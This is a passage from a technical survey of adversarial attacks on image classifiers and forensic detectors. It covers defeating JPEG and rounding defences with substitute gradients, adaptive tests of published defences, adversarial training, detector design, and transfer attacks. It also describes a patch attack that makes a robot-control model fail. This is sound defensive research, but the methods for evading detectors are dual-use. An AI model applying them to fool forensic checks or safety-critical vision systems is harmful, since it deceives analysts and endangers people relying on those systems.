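There are two arguments for compression as a defence. One is that it destroys information, so the perturbation may be gone before the image reaches the classifier. The other is that rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) attributed the strength of their two best defences to randomness and non-differentiability.

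The information argument is conclusive only when the original and attacked images decode to the same picture. Liu and colleagues' rule guarantees this if the image starts on the JPEG grid and every quantization step is larger than 16ε. At quality 50, the smallest luminance step is 10, so the guarantee covers changes of up to about 0.6 grey levels, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit file can store. At quality 25, it covers changes of one grey level.

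Some perturbations beyond that limit survive compression, and they can be faint. Suppose the attacker moves the coefficient S(1, 0) by one full step of 11 in a tenth of a photograph's blocks. This adds a total squared error of 121 across the 64 pixels of each altered block, so the root-mean-square distortion of the whole picture is about 0.43 grey levels. The change remains after the picture is compressed again at quality 50. Neither its survival nor a zero derivative shows whether the change can fool a particular network.

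Athalye, Carlini and Wagner based a general criticism on this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven worked by making gradients useless. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. They also listed signs that an attack has failed for lack of a good gradient. For example, a single-step attack may work better than an iterative one, or an attack may fall short of 100% success even with unlimited distortion.

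### Replacing the derivative of rounding

Athalye and colleagues' remedy is to compress the image normally in the forward pass but use a different derivative in the backward pass. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. If c(x) is the compressed image and resembles x, the simplest substitute is the straight-through estimator, which here treats compression as if it changed nothing:

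gradient of g(c(x)) ≈ gradient of g, computed at c(x).

Suppose a coefficient is 3, the step is 11, and the score is 10 minus the decoded coefficient. The coefficient decodes to 0, so the score is 10 and its true derivative is zero. The substitute derivative is −1, so the attacker raises the coefficient to lower the score. At 4 and 5 the coefficient still decodes to 0, but at 6 it decodes to 11 and the score drops to −1.

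The forward pass has to use the real compression. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, some attacks failed completely and others became many times less effective. The attack also needs more steps because each one is inexact.

A year earlier, Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, had built a smooth version of JPEG. Colour conversion, averaging and the cosine transform already have derivatives, so they replaced only the rounding:

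round(x) + (x − round(x))³.

This approximation differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, and its derivative is 3(x − round(x))². The derivative is 0 in the middle of a rounding interval and rises to 0.75 at the edges, so the gradient gives more weight to coefficients that a small change can push into the next interval. The derivative is 0.72 for S(1, 0) = 5.4 with a step of 11, but 0.013 for a fine-detail coefficient of 6.57 with a step of 99.

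The choice of substitute for rounding can decide whether an attack works. In *AdvDrop*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked a ResNet-50 network by removing detail from photographs. Their attack adjusts the quantisation steps, starting from 1, until the network makes a mistake. It succeeded on 5.0% of images with ordinary rounding, 65.2% with Shin and Song's cubic formula, and 97.2% with a smooth curve that gradually steepens into a staircase. A defence tested with only one substitute may therefore look much stronger than it is.

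### When the quality setting differs from the assumed one

An attack computed for one quality setting may fail at another because the rounding intervals have different edges. If the attacker pushes a coefficient just past 5.5, a step of 11 rounds it up to 11, but a step of 22 rounds it down to 0. The attack can also fail under lighter compression. Quality 50 turns the earlier move from 5.4 to 5.6 into a change of 11, but without compression the change is only 0.2.

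An attacker who doesn't know which compression settings will be used usually averages the loss over several possible ones. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can combine the gradients from several settings at each step. Athalye and colleagues use the same method, called expectation over transformation, against defences that alter the image at random.

Shin and Song combined the gradients from four settings: no JPEG compression, and JPEG at qualities 75, 50 and 25. They gave each gradient the weight 1 − exp(Lᵢ)/Σ exp(Lⱼ), where Lᵢ is the network's loss at setting i. In an untargeted attack, this puts the most weight on the settings where the attack is doing worst.

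The method was tested on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ten steps of the iterated sign method. The table gives success rates for targeted attacks with a budget of 9 grey levels.

| Attack computed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 98.3% | 25.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quality 75 | 72.3% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| All four settings | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.4% | 82.9% |

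Shin and Song's text gives the last figure as 89.2%, apparently with two digits swapped. At a budget of 7 grey levels, an attack computed only for JPEG quality 25 succeeded 64.5% of the time at that quality but 1.3% of the time without JPEG. The combined attack succeeded 69.1% of the time at quality 25 and 97.2% of the time without JPEG. Shin and Song describe its result at quality 25 as a 691-fold improvement over the ordinary attack's 0.1%, but that 0.1% is a single image out of 1,000.

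The combined attack was tested only at the quality settings it was computed for, so these results do not show how well it works at settings in between. An attacker who can query the target could also search for its quality setting first.

There is less evidence about other codecs, because Shin and Song's experiments used only JPEG. JPEG2000 has no 8 by 8 blocks, so a perturbation tuned to the edges of JPEG's rounding intervals loses its advantage. Codecs generally preserve broad patterns, so these should still survive better than fine ones.

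### Choosing the stored coefficients

An attacker who delivers a JPEG file can choose the whole numbers stored in it. If the original coefficient is on the grid, the smallest change is one full step Q. This adds Q² to the squared distortion and, if the score is roughly linear, lowers the score by Q|G|, where G is the score's derivative with respect to the coefficient. The effect per unit of squared distortion is |G|/Q. At quality 50, the step is 11 for S(1, 0) and 99 for S(7, 7), so with equal derivatives, changing S(1, 0) has nine times the effect per unit of squared distortion. This is one reason to concentrate the perturbation in broad patterns.

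Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022) extend their pixel quantiser to JPEG in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*. The method still searches for a λ that makes the attack succeed, and can now also limit the largest change.

The pixel rule carries over to coefficients with a small change. Let S be the original coefficient and G now the derivative of the loss. If the attacked coefficient lies between the permitted values a and a + Q, the cost of storing a value s is (s − S)² + λGs. Comparing the two costs gives the rule:

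round up if S − a − Q/2 ≥ λG/2, and down otherwise.

Suppose S = 5.4, a = 0, Q = 11 and G = −0.02. The coefficient then rounds up once λ reaches 10, while a coefficient with S = 1 would need λ = 450. Rounding 5.4 up instead of down raises the squared error only from 29.2 to 31.4, because JPEG must move the coefficient a long way in either direction. The attacker can hide much of the perturbation within the error that compression makes anyway. This may help explain why Bonnet and colleagues report that their quantisation adds no extra distortion. They also report that the resulting JPEG images challenge defences based on JPEG compression.

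*DCT-Shield* (2025) perturbs the stored coefficients directly, without a separate rounding step. It is meant to protect photographs from AI editing tools. Because JPEG keeps only a quarter of the values in each colour array, the method has half as many numbers to adjust as a pixel-based attack.

AdvDrop's images also survive compression well, although Duan and colleagues did not design them for it. JPEG restored the correct class for fewer than 30% of them at any quality, while at quality 30 it did so for most images attacked with PGD. Duan and colleagues suggest that compressing an image that already lacks important detail only removes more of it.

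### Adaptive tests of published defences

Guo and colleagues tested five ways of processing an image before classification: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG, and two random methods. One drops pixels and fills the gaps smoothly. The other, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Their strongest defences kept accuracy above 60% under attack.

Athalye and colleagues reproduced these results on Inception v3, then attacked each defence knowing how it worked. They used the identity substitute for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, averaging for cropping, and both techniques for the random methods. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%, and the classifier gave every attacked image the class the attackers had chosen. They report a perturbation of about 1.3 grey levels in their table and ten times that in their text, but the smaller figure fits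 Guo and colleagues' own measure better. Quilting may be a stronger defence if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the defender performs it.

Feature squeezing reduces the number of levels per pixel value or smooths the image. It works well against faint perturbations from attacks that aren't designed to counter it. In Duan and colleagues' tests, rounding pixel values to 6 bits (steps of about 4 grey levels) cut DeepFool's success rate from 99% to 12.6%, but PGD, which used a larger perturbation, still succeeded 85.1% of the time. Shin and Song, citing earlier work by He and colleagues, note that adaptive attackers can defeat both bit-depth reduction and median filtering.

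Thermometer encoding is another form of coarse rounding. It replaces each pixel value with a row of on-off switches, and brighter pixels turn on more of them. Its designers' attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% with pixel changes of up to 8 grey levels. Athalye and colleagues replaced each switch with a ramp in the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 0%. When they combined the encoding with training on attacked images, accuracy under attack was 30%, compared with about 50% for that training alone.

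**Random compression** aims to stop the attacker from predicting the rounding. *Shield* (2018), a later defence by Das and colleagues, compresses each 8 by 8 block at a quality picked at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 784 blocks and therefore 4⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, but averaging a few random versions at each step can give the attacker a usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues did this against a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image, and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked on all ten of ten random versions.

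*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) compares six existing defences under BPDA. After 50 rounds, accuracy was below 5% for Shield, ordinary JPEG, bit-depth reduction and two others, but not for the defence by Liu and colleagues. Some new random defences also resisted the attack. The paper attributes this to their output differing so much from their input that the identity function is no longer a good substitute for them. An attacker could still try a better substitute.

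Halftoning sets every colour value to 0 or 255 and, like the dithering defence described earlier, passes rounding errors to neighbouring pixels. *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples* (Lo and Patel, 2021) combined it with training on attacked images. The paper tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against PGD with a budget of 8 grey levels and the identity substitute.

| Processing | Ordinary training, normal images | Ordinary training, attacked | Trained on attacked images, normal images | Trained on attacked images, attacked |
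|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 51.2% |
| JPEG, level 30 of 100 | 90.1% | 3.0% | 25.0% | 39.0% |
| 1 bit per value | 78.9% | 15.3% | 71.7% | 47.3% |
| Halftoning | 88.6% | 9.5% | 84.4% | 60.0% |

Halftoning gave the best result after training on attacked images, but the test was weak. The attack took only five steps, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. In the JPEG row, the retrained network classified attacked images better than normal ones, which should never happen with a sound attack because the attacker can always submit the original image. The identity substitute also approximates halftoning poorly, since halftoning turns a mid-grey pixel black or white. Lo and Patel count this difficulty as an advantage of the method, but it means the 60.0% may partly reflect a poor gradient.

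### A robot-control model behind JPEG

In a more recent test, compression kept much of its effect against an adaptive attacker. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) attacks π₀, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The model refines random numbers into a series of movements in ten steps. The attack optimises a small coloured patch to change the first refinement step as much as possible, and the error carries through the rest.

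The patch measures 32 by 32 pixels and covers about 2% of the view from the robot's wrist camera. Its pixels can take any value, so it is plainly visible, unlike the faint perturbations discussed so far. Tae and Lee computed one patch from 696 camera frames and used it unchanged on 40 simulated tasks, with ten trials each. The robot completed 95% of the trials without the patch, and adding the patch made it fail 99.8% of the trials it would otherwise have completed. In the runs they examined closely, the gripper closed almost immediately, before the arm was near any object.

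When the camera images were compressed with JPEG at quality 75 and above, the patch still succeeded 75–100% of the time on two of the four groups of tasks and 38–94% on a third. At quality 50 and below, its success rate was 0–12% on these three groups. On the fourth group, which has longer tasks, it levelled off at 16–21%. The success rate counts only the loss relative to the robot's performance on compressed images without the patch, so it excludes failures caused by compression alone.

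When Tae and Lee included JPEG in the optimisation, the attack's success rate at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%, still far below the nearly 100% without compression. They conclude that JPEG can serve as a simple mitigation but not as a general defence against adaptive attacks.

The remaining gap may exist because the patch's effect depends sharply on its strength. In a separate test, patches that changed pixels by at most about 13 grey levels succeeded no more than 8.2% of the time, while patches with a limit of about 26 succeeded 97% of the time. If compression weakens the patch below such a threshold, most of the effect disappears. Tae and Lee report only one adaptive attack at one compression quality, and do not say how they differentiated the rounding. A better attack could do more damage than the one that produced the 28.7% result.

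### Protecting photographs from model training

People can also use perturbations defensively, to protect their own photographs. DreamBooth can train an image generator to produce fake pictures of a person from four to eight real ones. *MetaCloak-JPEG* adds perturbations meant to disrupt this training, but social networks may compress the pictures before anyone downloads them, which could erase the perturbations.

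The method changes pixel values by up to 8 grey levels over 200 steps. It compresses most of the intermediate images with JPEG, starting near quality 95 and gradually extending the range down to 50. It also applies random blurs, flips and crops to help the perturbation survive other changes.

The study measures protection by the denoising loss, the error an image generator makes when it reconstructs a photograph from a noisy version. A higher loss means more disruption. The table compares the method with unprotected photographs and with PhotoGuard, an earlier protection method. The last column gives the increase in loss over unprotected photographs as a share of the increase at quality 100.

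| JPEG quality | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak-JPEG | Protection remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.269 | 0.481 | 100% |
| 95 | 0.170 | 0.237 | 0.335 | 46% |
| 90 | 0.238 | 0.215 | 0.304 | 18% |
| 85 | 0.244 | 0.195 | 0.350 | 30% |
| 80 | 0.222 | 0.226 | 0.368 | 41% |
| 75 | 0.185 | 0.171 | 0.303 | 33% |
| 70 | 0.222 | 0.185 | 0.305 | 23% |
| 60 | 0.156 | 0.304 | 0.320 | 46% |
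| 50 | 0.241 | 0.194 | 0.339 | 27% |

By this measure, between 18% and 46% of the protection survives at quality settings from 95 to 50. The study's headline survival rate of 91.3% instead measures how well the perturbation keeps its direction and size. The formula for that rate takes a square root, and without it the rate would be about 83%.

The results are too noisy to show how protection depends on quality. The loss for unprotected photographs varies by a factor of two with no clear pattern, and each figure averages only eight random samples. At quality 90, the difference between protected and unprotected photographs is smaller than its standard error. The experiment used four photographs and did not test whether DreamBooth could still produce convincing fakes. The published table still has an instruction below it to fill in the exact numbers, so the figures may not be final.

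It is also uncertain why the method works. The study argues that differentiating through JPEG makes the attack use frequencies that survive compression. But the method's backward pass undoes each transform exactly and treats rounding as changing nothing, so it returns the generator's gradient at the compressed image without favouring any frequency. Any preference for broad patterns must come from repeatedly computing that gradient on compressed images. The study leaves testing this component to future work. It also claims to be the first to make perturbations robust by passing gradients through JPEG, but Shin and Song did this in 2017.

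## The trade-off between distortion and success

An attack that has to survive rounding or compression usually needs a larger perturbation than one that only has to fool the classifier on the attacker's own computer. When the attacker knows the classifier, extra distortion can cause a wrong decision on an image that starts far from the decision boundary, push an image further past the boundary, or help the attack survive later changes to the file. A distortion figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of these purposes the distortion served.

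### The price of a margin

On a linear classifier, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length g(x)/‖w‖. To push the score down to −m, the attacker needs a length of

(g(x) + m)/‖w‖,

so a margin of m adds m/‖w‖, whatever the image's starting score.

Tolerance of later processing costs more if the processing weakens the perturbation itself. Suppose it keeps only a share k of the perturbation's effect and also raises the score by up to t. A perturbation of length L then leaves a final score of at most g(x) − kL‖w‖ + t, so the attacker needs

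L ≥ (g(x) + t)/(k‖w‖).

The earlier image has a score of 4 and is 0.2 grey levels of root-mean-square distortion from the boundary, so its score falls by 20 for each grey level of distortion.

| Aim | Distortion | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the boundary | 0.2 | 62.1 dB |
| Reach a margin of 2 | 0.3 | 58.6 dB |
| Survive processing with k = 0.5 and t = 1 | 0.5 | 54.2 dB |

The attack in the last row has a margin of 6 before processing. An attack on an image with a starting score of 10 would need a perturbation of 1.1 grey levels and a margin of 12 to survive the same processing. A margin that is large enough for one image can therefore be too small for another. If the attacker expects processing to weaken the perturbation, enlarging every perturbation by the same factor is safer than requiring the same margin for every image.

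For a neural network, the length of the gradient replaces ‖w‖, and these formulas are only local estimates. They still show why attacking a classifier with small gradients takes more distortion, both to cross the decision boundary and to reach a given margin beyond it.

### Measured margins on support-vector detectors

Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off on their detectors for histogram equalisation and median filtering. They converted each detector's score to an output between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at the decision boundary, and ran the pixel-domain attack until the output fell to a chosen threshold. The table gives the average PSNR over 600 images.

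| Manipulation to hide | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive histogram equalisation | 54.49 dB | 53.09 dB | 51.96 dB |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 56.77 dB | 56.43 dB | 54.17 dB |
| Median filter, 5 × 5 | 56.79 dB | 55.51 dB | 53.37 dB |
| Median filter, 7 × 7 | 56.43 dB | 54.73 dB | 52.63 dB |

A PSNR of 54.49 dB corresponds to a mean squared error of 65,025/10^5.449, or 0.23, the same error as changing 23% of the pixels by one grey level. At 51.96 dB, the equivalent share is 41%. For the 3 × 3 median filter, the share rises from 14% to 25%.

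Across the four detectors, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the root-mean-square distortion by 34% to 55% and multiplies the equivalent number of one-level changes by 1.8 to 2.4. The attack changes the most influential pixels first, so reaching the lower threshold requires changing pixels that have less and less influence.

The distortion an attack needs also depends on how the detector scales its features. When Chen and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation, their feature-domain attack on the 3 × 3 median-filter detector needed many rounds just to reach an output of 0.45. By then the squared length of the change was 38% of the feature vector's squared length.

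Lorch and colleagues chose how far past the decision boundary to push an image by comparing its score with those of pristine images. Against an ordinary two-class support-vector machine that detects resizing, their attack needed an average distortion of 0.193 grey levels to cross the boundary. It needed 0.282 to reach the 1st percentile of pristine scores, 0.322 to reach the median and 0.355 to reach the 90th percentile. Moving from the boundary to the 1st percentile, a range that contains almost no pristine images, added more distortion than moving from there to the 90th percentile.

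An attacked image that only just reaches the boundary stands out, because hardly any pristine image scores so low. A defender could catch it by moving the threshold until it rejects 1% of pristine images. Lorch and colleagues give this as one reason for an attacker to push the image past the boundary by some margin. They also cite the possibility that the file will change in transit and the attacker's imperfect knowledge of the detector.

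### Success rates and averages in isolation

In tests on ImageNet by Zhang and colleagues, five attacks that each computed 100 gradients all succeeded on every photograph. But their average distortions ranged from 0.14 grey levels for boundary projection to 2.41 for the iterated sign method.

Average distortion counts only successful attacks, as in the earlier handwritten-digit example. Zhang and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 in two ways, with the same number of gradient computations. One run tried five values of the constant c for 20 steps each, and the other used one value for 100 steps.

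| Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10 | Success rate | Average distortion | Success within 3.2 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five values, 20 steps each | 99% | 2.6 | 81% |
| One value, 100 steps | 87% | 1.7 | 76% |

The single-value run looks much better by average distortion, but it fooled the network on fewer images within the same limit.

The same bias can make a useful defence look harmful. Zhang and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with 20 steps of DDN before and after training it on attacked images. After training, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 51%, and it succeeded mostly on easy images. The average distortion therefore fell from 12.8 to 11.7 grey levels, which made the classifier look easier to fool. With 100 steps the attack always succeeded, and the average rose from 12.8 before training to 14.6 after it.

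### Adversarial training

Training a network on attacked images is called adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for network parameters that make the average loss J small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimise the average over x of [ max J(x + δ) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so the trainer runs an attack instead. As the network changes, old attacked images lose their effect, so the trainer has to keep producing new ones. This makes training slow, so faster attacks are useful.

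Training a network on images from a weak attack gives it only a weak defence. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that the most efficient reliable attack needed a distortion of 0.97 grey levels to fool an ordinarily trained network. Training with the single-step sign method raised this to only 1.10, while training with 20 steps of DDN or boundary projection raised it to 3.1 or 3.2.

Bonnet and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained using Euclidean PGD. With their quantiser, a distortion of 0.5 grey levels was enough for every attack to fool the ordinary network on most photographs. They had to extend the distortion axis to 14 grey levels to show the curves for the adversarially trained network. The four photographs described earlier, on which both networks made the same mistakes, illustrate this difference in distortion.

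| Photograph | Distortion, ordinary network | Distortion, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.32 | 6.91 |
| Baseball | 0.51 | 9.68 |
| Zebra | 0.42 | 8.79 |
| School bus | 0.45 | 11.82 |

The second network needed 19 to 26 times as much distortion. These ratios come from some of the cases with the worst visible distortion, so the typical ratio may be smaller.

Rounding does not erase perturbations this large. It raises a distortion of 7 grey levels only to about 7.006, and a slight margin is enough for the perturbation to survive. In these four cases, the quantiser produced slightly less distortion than ordinary rounding, for example 6.91 instead of 7.16 for the street sign.

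Combining adversarial training with rounding therefore does not produce a stronger defence. Rounding works against faint perturbations, but an adversarially trained network forces the attacker to use strong ones. Compression must also remove more. To cancel a perturbation of 7 grey levels completely, it would have to degrade the attacked image to a PSNR of about 31 dB.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on the same 1,000 photographs without an attack, from 92.7% for the ordinary network to 69.1% for the adversarially trained one. Average confidence in correct answers also fell, from 0.88 to 0.60.

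### Robust accuracy today

Researchers usually summarise the results of adversarial training by robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack at a fixed budget. This corresponds to one point on the success–distortion curve. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four leading ImageNet networks. The attack used, AutoAttack, could change each pixel value by up to 4 grey levels. The last column is the robust accuracy divided by the accuracy without an attack.

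| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 59% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 67% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 76% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 78% |

This is a large improvement over the ordinary ResNet-18, which misclassified almost every photograph after a change of one grey level. But an attacker limited to 4 grey levels can still make the best of the four networks misclassify about a fifth of the photographs it would otherwise get right.

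*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking whose newest model dates from 2024. The highest robust accuracy was 62.12% on ImageNet at 4 grey levels, 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8, and 44.78% on CIFAR-100 at 8.

Papers on robust models rarely report the same network's accuracy after ordinary training, so Bunzel collected those figures separately. On average, the robust ImageNet models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on normal images than ordinarily trained networks of the same design. The gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, although many of those comparisons use a closely related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

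A network with high robust accuracy resists small changes to ordinary photographs, but it may still classify other images differently than people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks tested agreed with the participants about half the time.

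The four networks' average agreement with people had to be 50%, because when two networks give opposite answers to a two-way choice, exactly one of them agrees with any given person. That average therefore doesn't measure how well the networks match human judgment. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to create the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

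### A detector that encloses pristine images

Forensic analysts can also make attacks harder by changing the shape of the region that a detector classifies as pristine. A two-class detector divides the whole feature space between pristine and manipulated images, including regions with no training examples of either. An attacker can evade detection by moving a manipulated image into an empty region that the detector classifies as pristine.

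A one-class detector learns from a single class and draws a closed boundary around it. When trained on pristine images, it rejects everything outside that boundary, leaving no empty regions for an attacker to exploit. However, its accuracy on ordinary inputs suffers because its training includes no manipulated images.

Barni and colleagues combined the two approaches in a one-and-a-half-class detector, a design that Biggio and others had proposed for detecting spam and malware. It has four support-vector machines. One is an ordinary two-class detector, one encloses the pristine images, and one encloses the manipulated images. These three use the 686 SPAM features. The fourth receives only their scores and encloses the score combinations typical of pristine images.

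Without attacks, the combined detector was almost as good as the two-class detector, with an AUC of 0.99 compared with 1 for all three manipulations tested. After JPEG compression at quality 85, the combined detector was 88% accurate at detecting resizing, compared with 90% for the two-class detector and 71% for the one-class detector trained on pristine images.

Barni and colleagues then attacked 100 manipulated images per task, with full knowledge of the detector and no safety margin. Images that fooled the two-class detector never fooled the combined one. Attacks on the combined detector itself always succeeded but needed more distortion.

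| Manipulation to hide | Mean squared error, two-class | Mean squared error, combined | Pixels changed, two-class | Pixels changed, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| Median filtering | 0.22 | 0.60 | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.27 | 0.43 | 12.3% | 15.1% |

The mean squared error rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7, with the largest increase for median filtering. The paper's description of these increases does not match its own table. The attacker needed 26% to 65% more root-mean-square distortion, and the PSNR stayed above 50 dB in every case.

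The combined detector accepted attacked images that one of its components had correctly rejected, which should have been a warning. All the attacked images it accepted fooled its two-class component, but only 1% to 23% of them fooled the component that draws a boundary around pristine images.

### Why the advantage disappeared at higher margins

Lorch and colleagues re-examined the design with their faster attack and a range of safety margins. The table gives the average distortion, in grey levels, of attacks that hide resizing. Each margin is the percentage of pristine images that the attacked image must outscore, except that 0 means it must land just past the boundary. The last column is for their repaired version of the design.

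| Margin | Two-class | One-and-a-half-class | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.224 | 0.264 |
| 1 | 0.282 | 0.236 | 0.280 |
| 25 | 0.304 | 0.268 | 0.306 |
| 50 | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.343 |
| 75 | 0.340 | 0.305 | 0.407 |
| 90 | 0.355 | 0.329 | 0.476 |

The one-and-a-half-class detector was harder to fool than the plain two-class detector only when the attack stopped at the boundary, a margin of zero. At every higher margin, fooling the two-class detector took more distortion. Barni and colleagues had tested only a margin of zero, so they could not have noticed the reversal.

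Lorch and colleagues found three causes, all in the machine that combines the scores:

- **Scale.** The three scores can have very different ranges, but the combining machine measures distance with one common width. It then effectively ignores the scores with small ranges. In a detector of blurring, the two one-class scores were almost a hundred times smaller than the two-class score, and the combined detector was no harder to fool than the two-class one.
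- **Size.** The training procedure enlarges the accepted region to include as many pristine images as possible. The region can then extend into places where the component detectors would reject an image.
- **Shape.** The accepted region is roughly an ellipsoid, with the highest confidence at its centre. An attacked image therefore gets the best final score when its component scores are moderate, and moderate scores are cheap to reach.

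The shape explains the reversal. A larger margin means moving ever further from the manipulated images on the two-class detector, but towards the middle of a fairly small region on the combined detector.

Their fix replaces the combining machine with a simple rule that rescales the three scores to the same variance and accepts an image only if each passes its own threshold. The rule is a hard step with no useful gradient, so they smoothed it to keep the attack from failing for that reason alone. At margins of 1 or more, an attacker had to fool all three components on nearly every image. At a margin of 90, the distortion was 34% higher than for the two-class detector.

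The rule depends on accurate component detectors. For median filtering, the detector that encloses pristine images was only 95% accurate. Lorch and colleagues had to loosen the thresholds to avoid rejecting too many pristine images, and at margins of 0 and 1 the repaired version was easier to fool than the two-class detector.

Replacing support-vector machines with a neural network would reduce robustness far more than any of these designs improves it. Lorch and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0, a common image network, on the same three tasks. It made no errors without an attack, but an average distortion of 0.041 grey levels was enough to stop it from detecting resizing. That is less than a sixth of the distortion needed to fool the repaired detector, and on a patch of 512 by 512 pixels it is equivalent to changing about 440 pixels by one grey level. Hiding median filtering took about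 150 such changes.

Barni and colleagues found a smaller difference with a different network and attack. Their network was easier to fool than the two-class support-vector machine for resizing and median filtering. It was harder to fool for histogram equalisation, where the attack took a mean squared error of 0.347, against 0.27 for the support-vector machine. The comparison is less clear because the network was worse at its task, with a test accuracy of 81% to 98% on individual patches.

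### What PSNR leaves out

The value of forcing more distortion depends on whether anyone can notice it. PSNR indicates this only at the extremes. Bonnet and colleagues produced imperceptible perturbations of 0.3 to 0.5 grey levels, at 54 dB or more, and plainly visible ones of 7 to 12 grey levels, at 27 to 31 dB. They concluded that future work needs a measure closer to human perception than Euclidean distance.

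PSNR does not depend on where the errors in an image are. Raising every pixel of a photograph by one grey level gives a PSNR of 48.13 dB and makes the picture imperceptibly brighter. Raising a single square that covers 1% of the picture by 10 grey levels also gives 48.13 dB, but the square would probably be visible against a clear sky.

PSNR also gives equally strong errors the same weight whether their patterns are broad or fine. People notice errors in fine patterns less, which is why JPEG generally uses larger steps for fine patterns.

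In forensic tests, PSNR also measures the distance from the manipulated image, because the forger starts with that image. Someone who sees the finished forgery doesn't have that image for comparison and can judge only whether the picture looks natural.

All the attacks on support-vector detectors described here have an average PSNR above 50 dB, so they differ little in visibility. Lorch and colleagues value the extra distortion because it gives the analyst a better chance of detecting the attack itself. They cite earlier work in which forgers hid traces of compression by restoring the normal statistics of the first digits of an image's frequency coefficients, but disturbed the statistics of the second digits in the process.

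PSNR is also a poor guide to this kind of detection. Shifting 20% of the pixels by one grey level gives 55.12 dB whether the pixels are scattered at random or arranged in regular stripes. SPAM features count the differences between neighbouring pixels, which the two arrangements change in very different ways.

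## Attacks on detectors the attacker does not have

The distances in the previous section are for an attacker who has the exact detector. An attacker without it depends on transfer, which means that an attack computed on one network (the source network) also fools the analyst's detector (the target network).

A transferred attack can fail even if the image reaches the target detector unchanged, because that detector's decision boundary differs from that of the detector the attacker used. Rounding and compression can make an attack fail by changing the image, even when the boundary is the same.

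### Two boundaries

Two linear detectors show how much this matters. Let their weight vectors be w and w′, with an angle θ between them. The attacker has only the detector with weights w and moves the image by a length L in the direction −w. The other detector's score then falls by L‖w′‖cos θ. If the image starts at a distance d′ from that detector's boundary, it crosses only when

L ≥ d′/cos θ.

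Suppose both boundaries are 0.2 grey levels away and cos θ is 0.1. An attack that stops at the source's boundary covers a tenth of the distance to the target's. Crossing the target's boundary takes a distortion of 2 grey levels, which lowers the PSNR from 62 to 42 dB. If cos θ is zero or negative, no perturbation in this direction crosses the target's boundary, however large it is.

Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors*, describe the same problem in terms of features. An attacker can try to give a manipulated image the features of a pristine one, or just push it across the nearest part of the detector's decision boundary. Crossing the boundary is easier, but the resulting features may not resemble those of any pristine image, so a detector with a slightly different boundary can still classify the image as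 manipulated.

### A change of one grey level

To measure transfer, Gragnaniello and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method with a change of one grey level, the weakest version that survives rounding. They compared four detectors:

- a support-vector machine with features similar to SPAM
- a small network whose first layer filters out most of the picture's content
- a network that computes SPAM-like features and then refines them through training
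- Xception, a general-purpose network with 42 layers

The detectors were trained on small patches from six cameras and tested on patches from three others. Without an attack, the detectors caught 88% to 100% of the manipulated patches. The table gives the detection rates after an attack computed on the small network.

| Manipulation | Small network (attacked) | Support-vector machine | SPAM-like network | Xception |
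|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong blur | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.2% |
| Enlarging by half | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 0.0% | 86.7% | 45.4% | 10.5% |
| Median filter, 7 × 7 | 0.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 26.6% |

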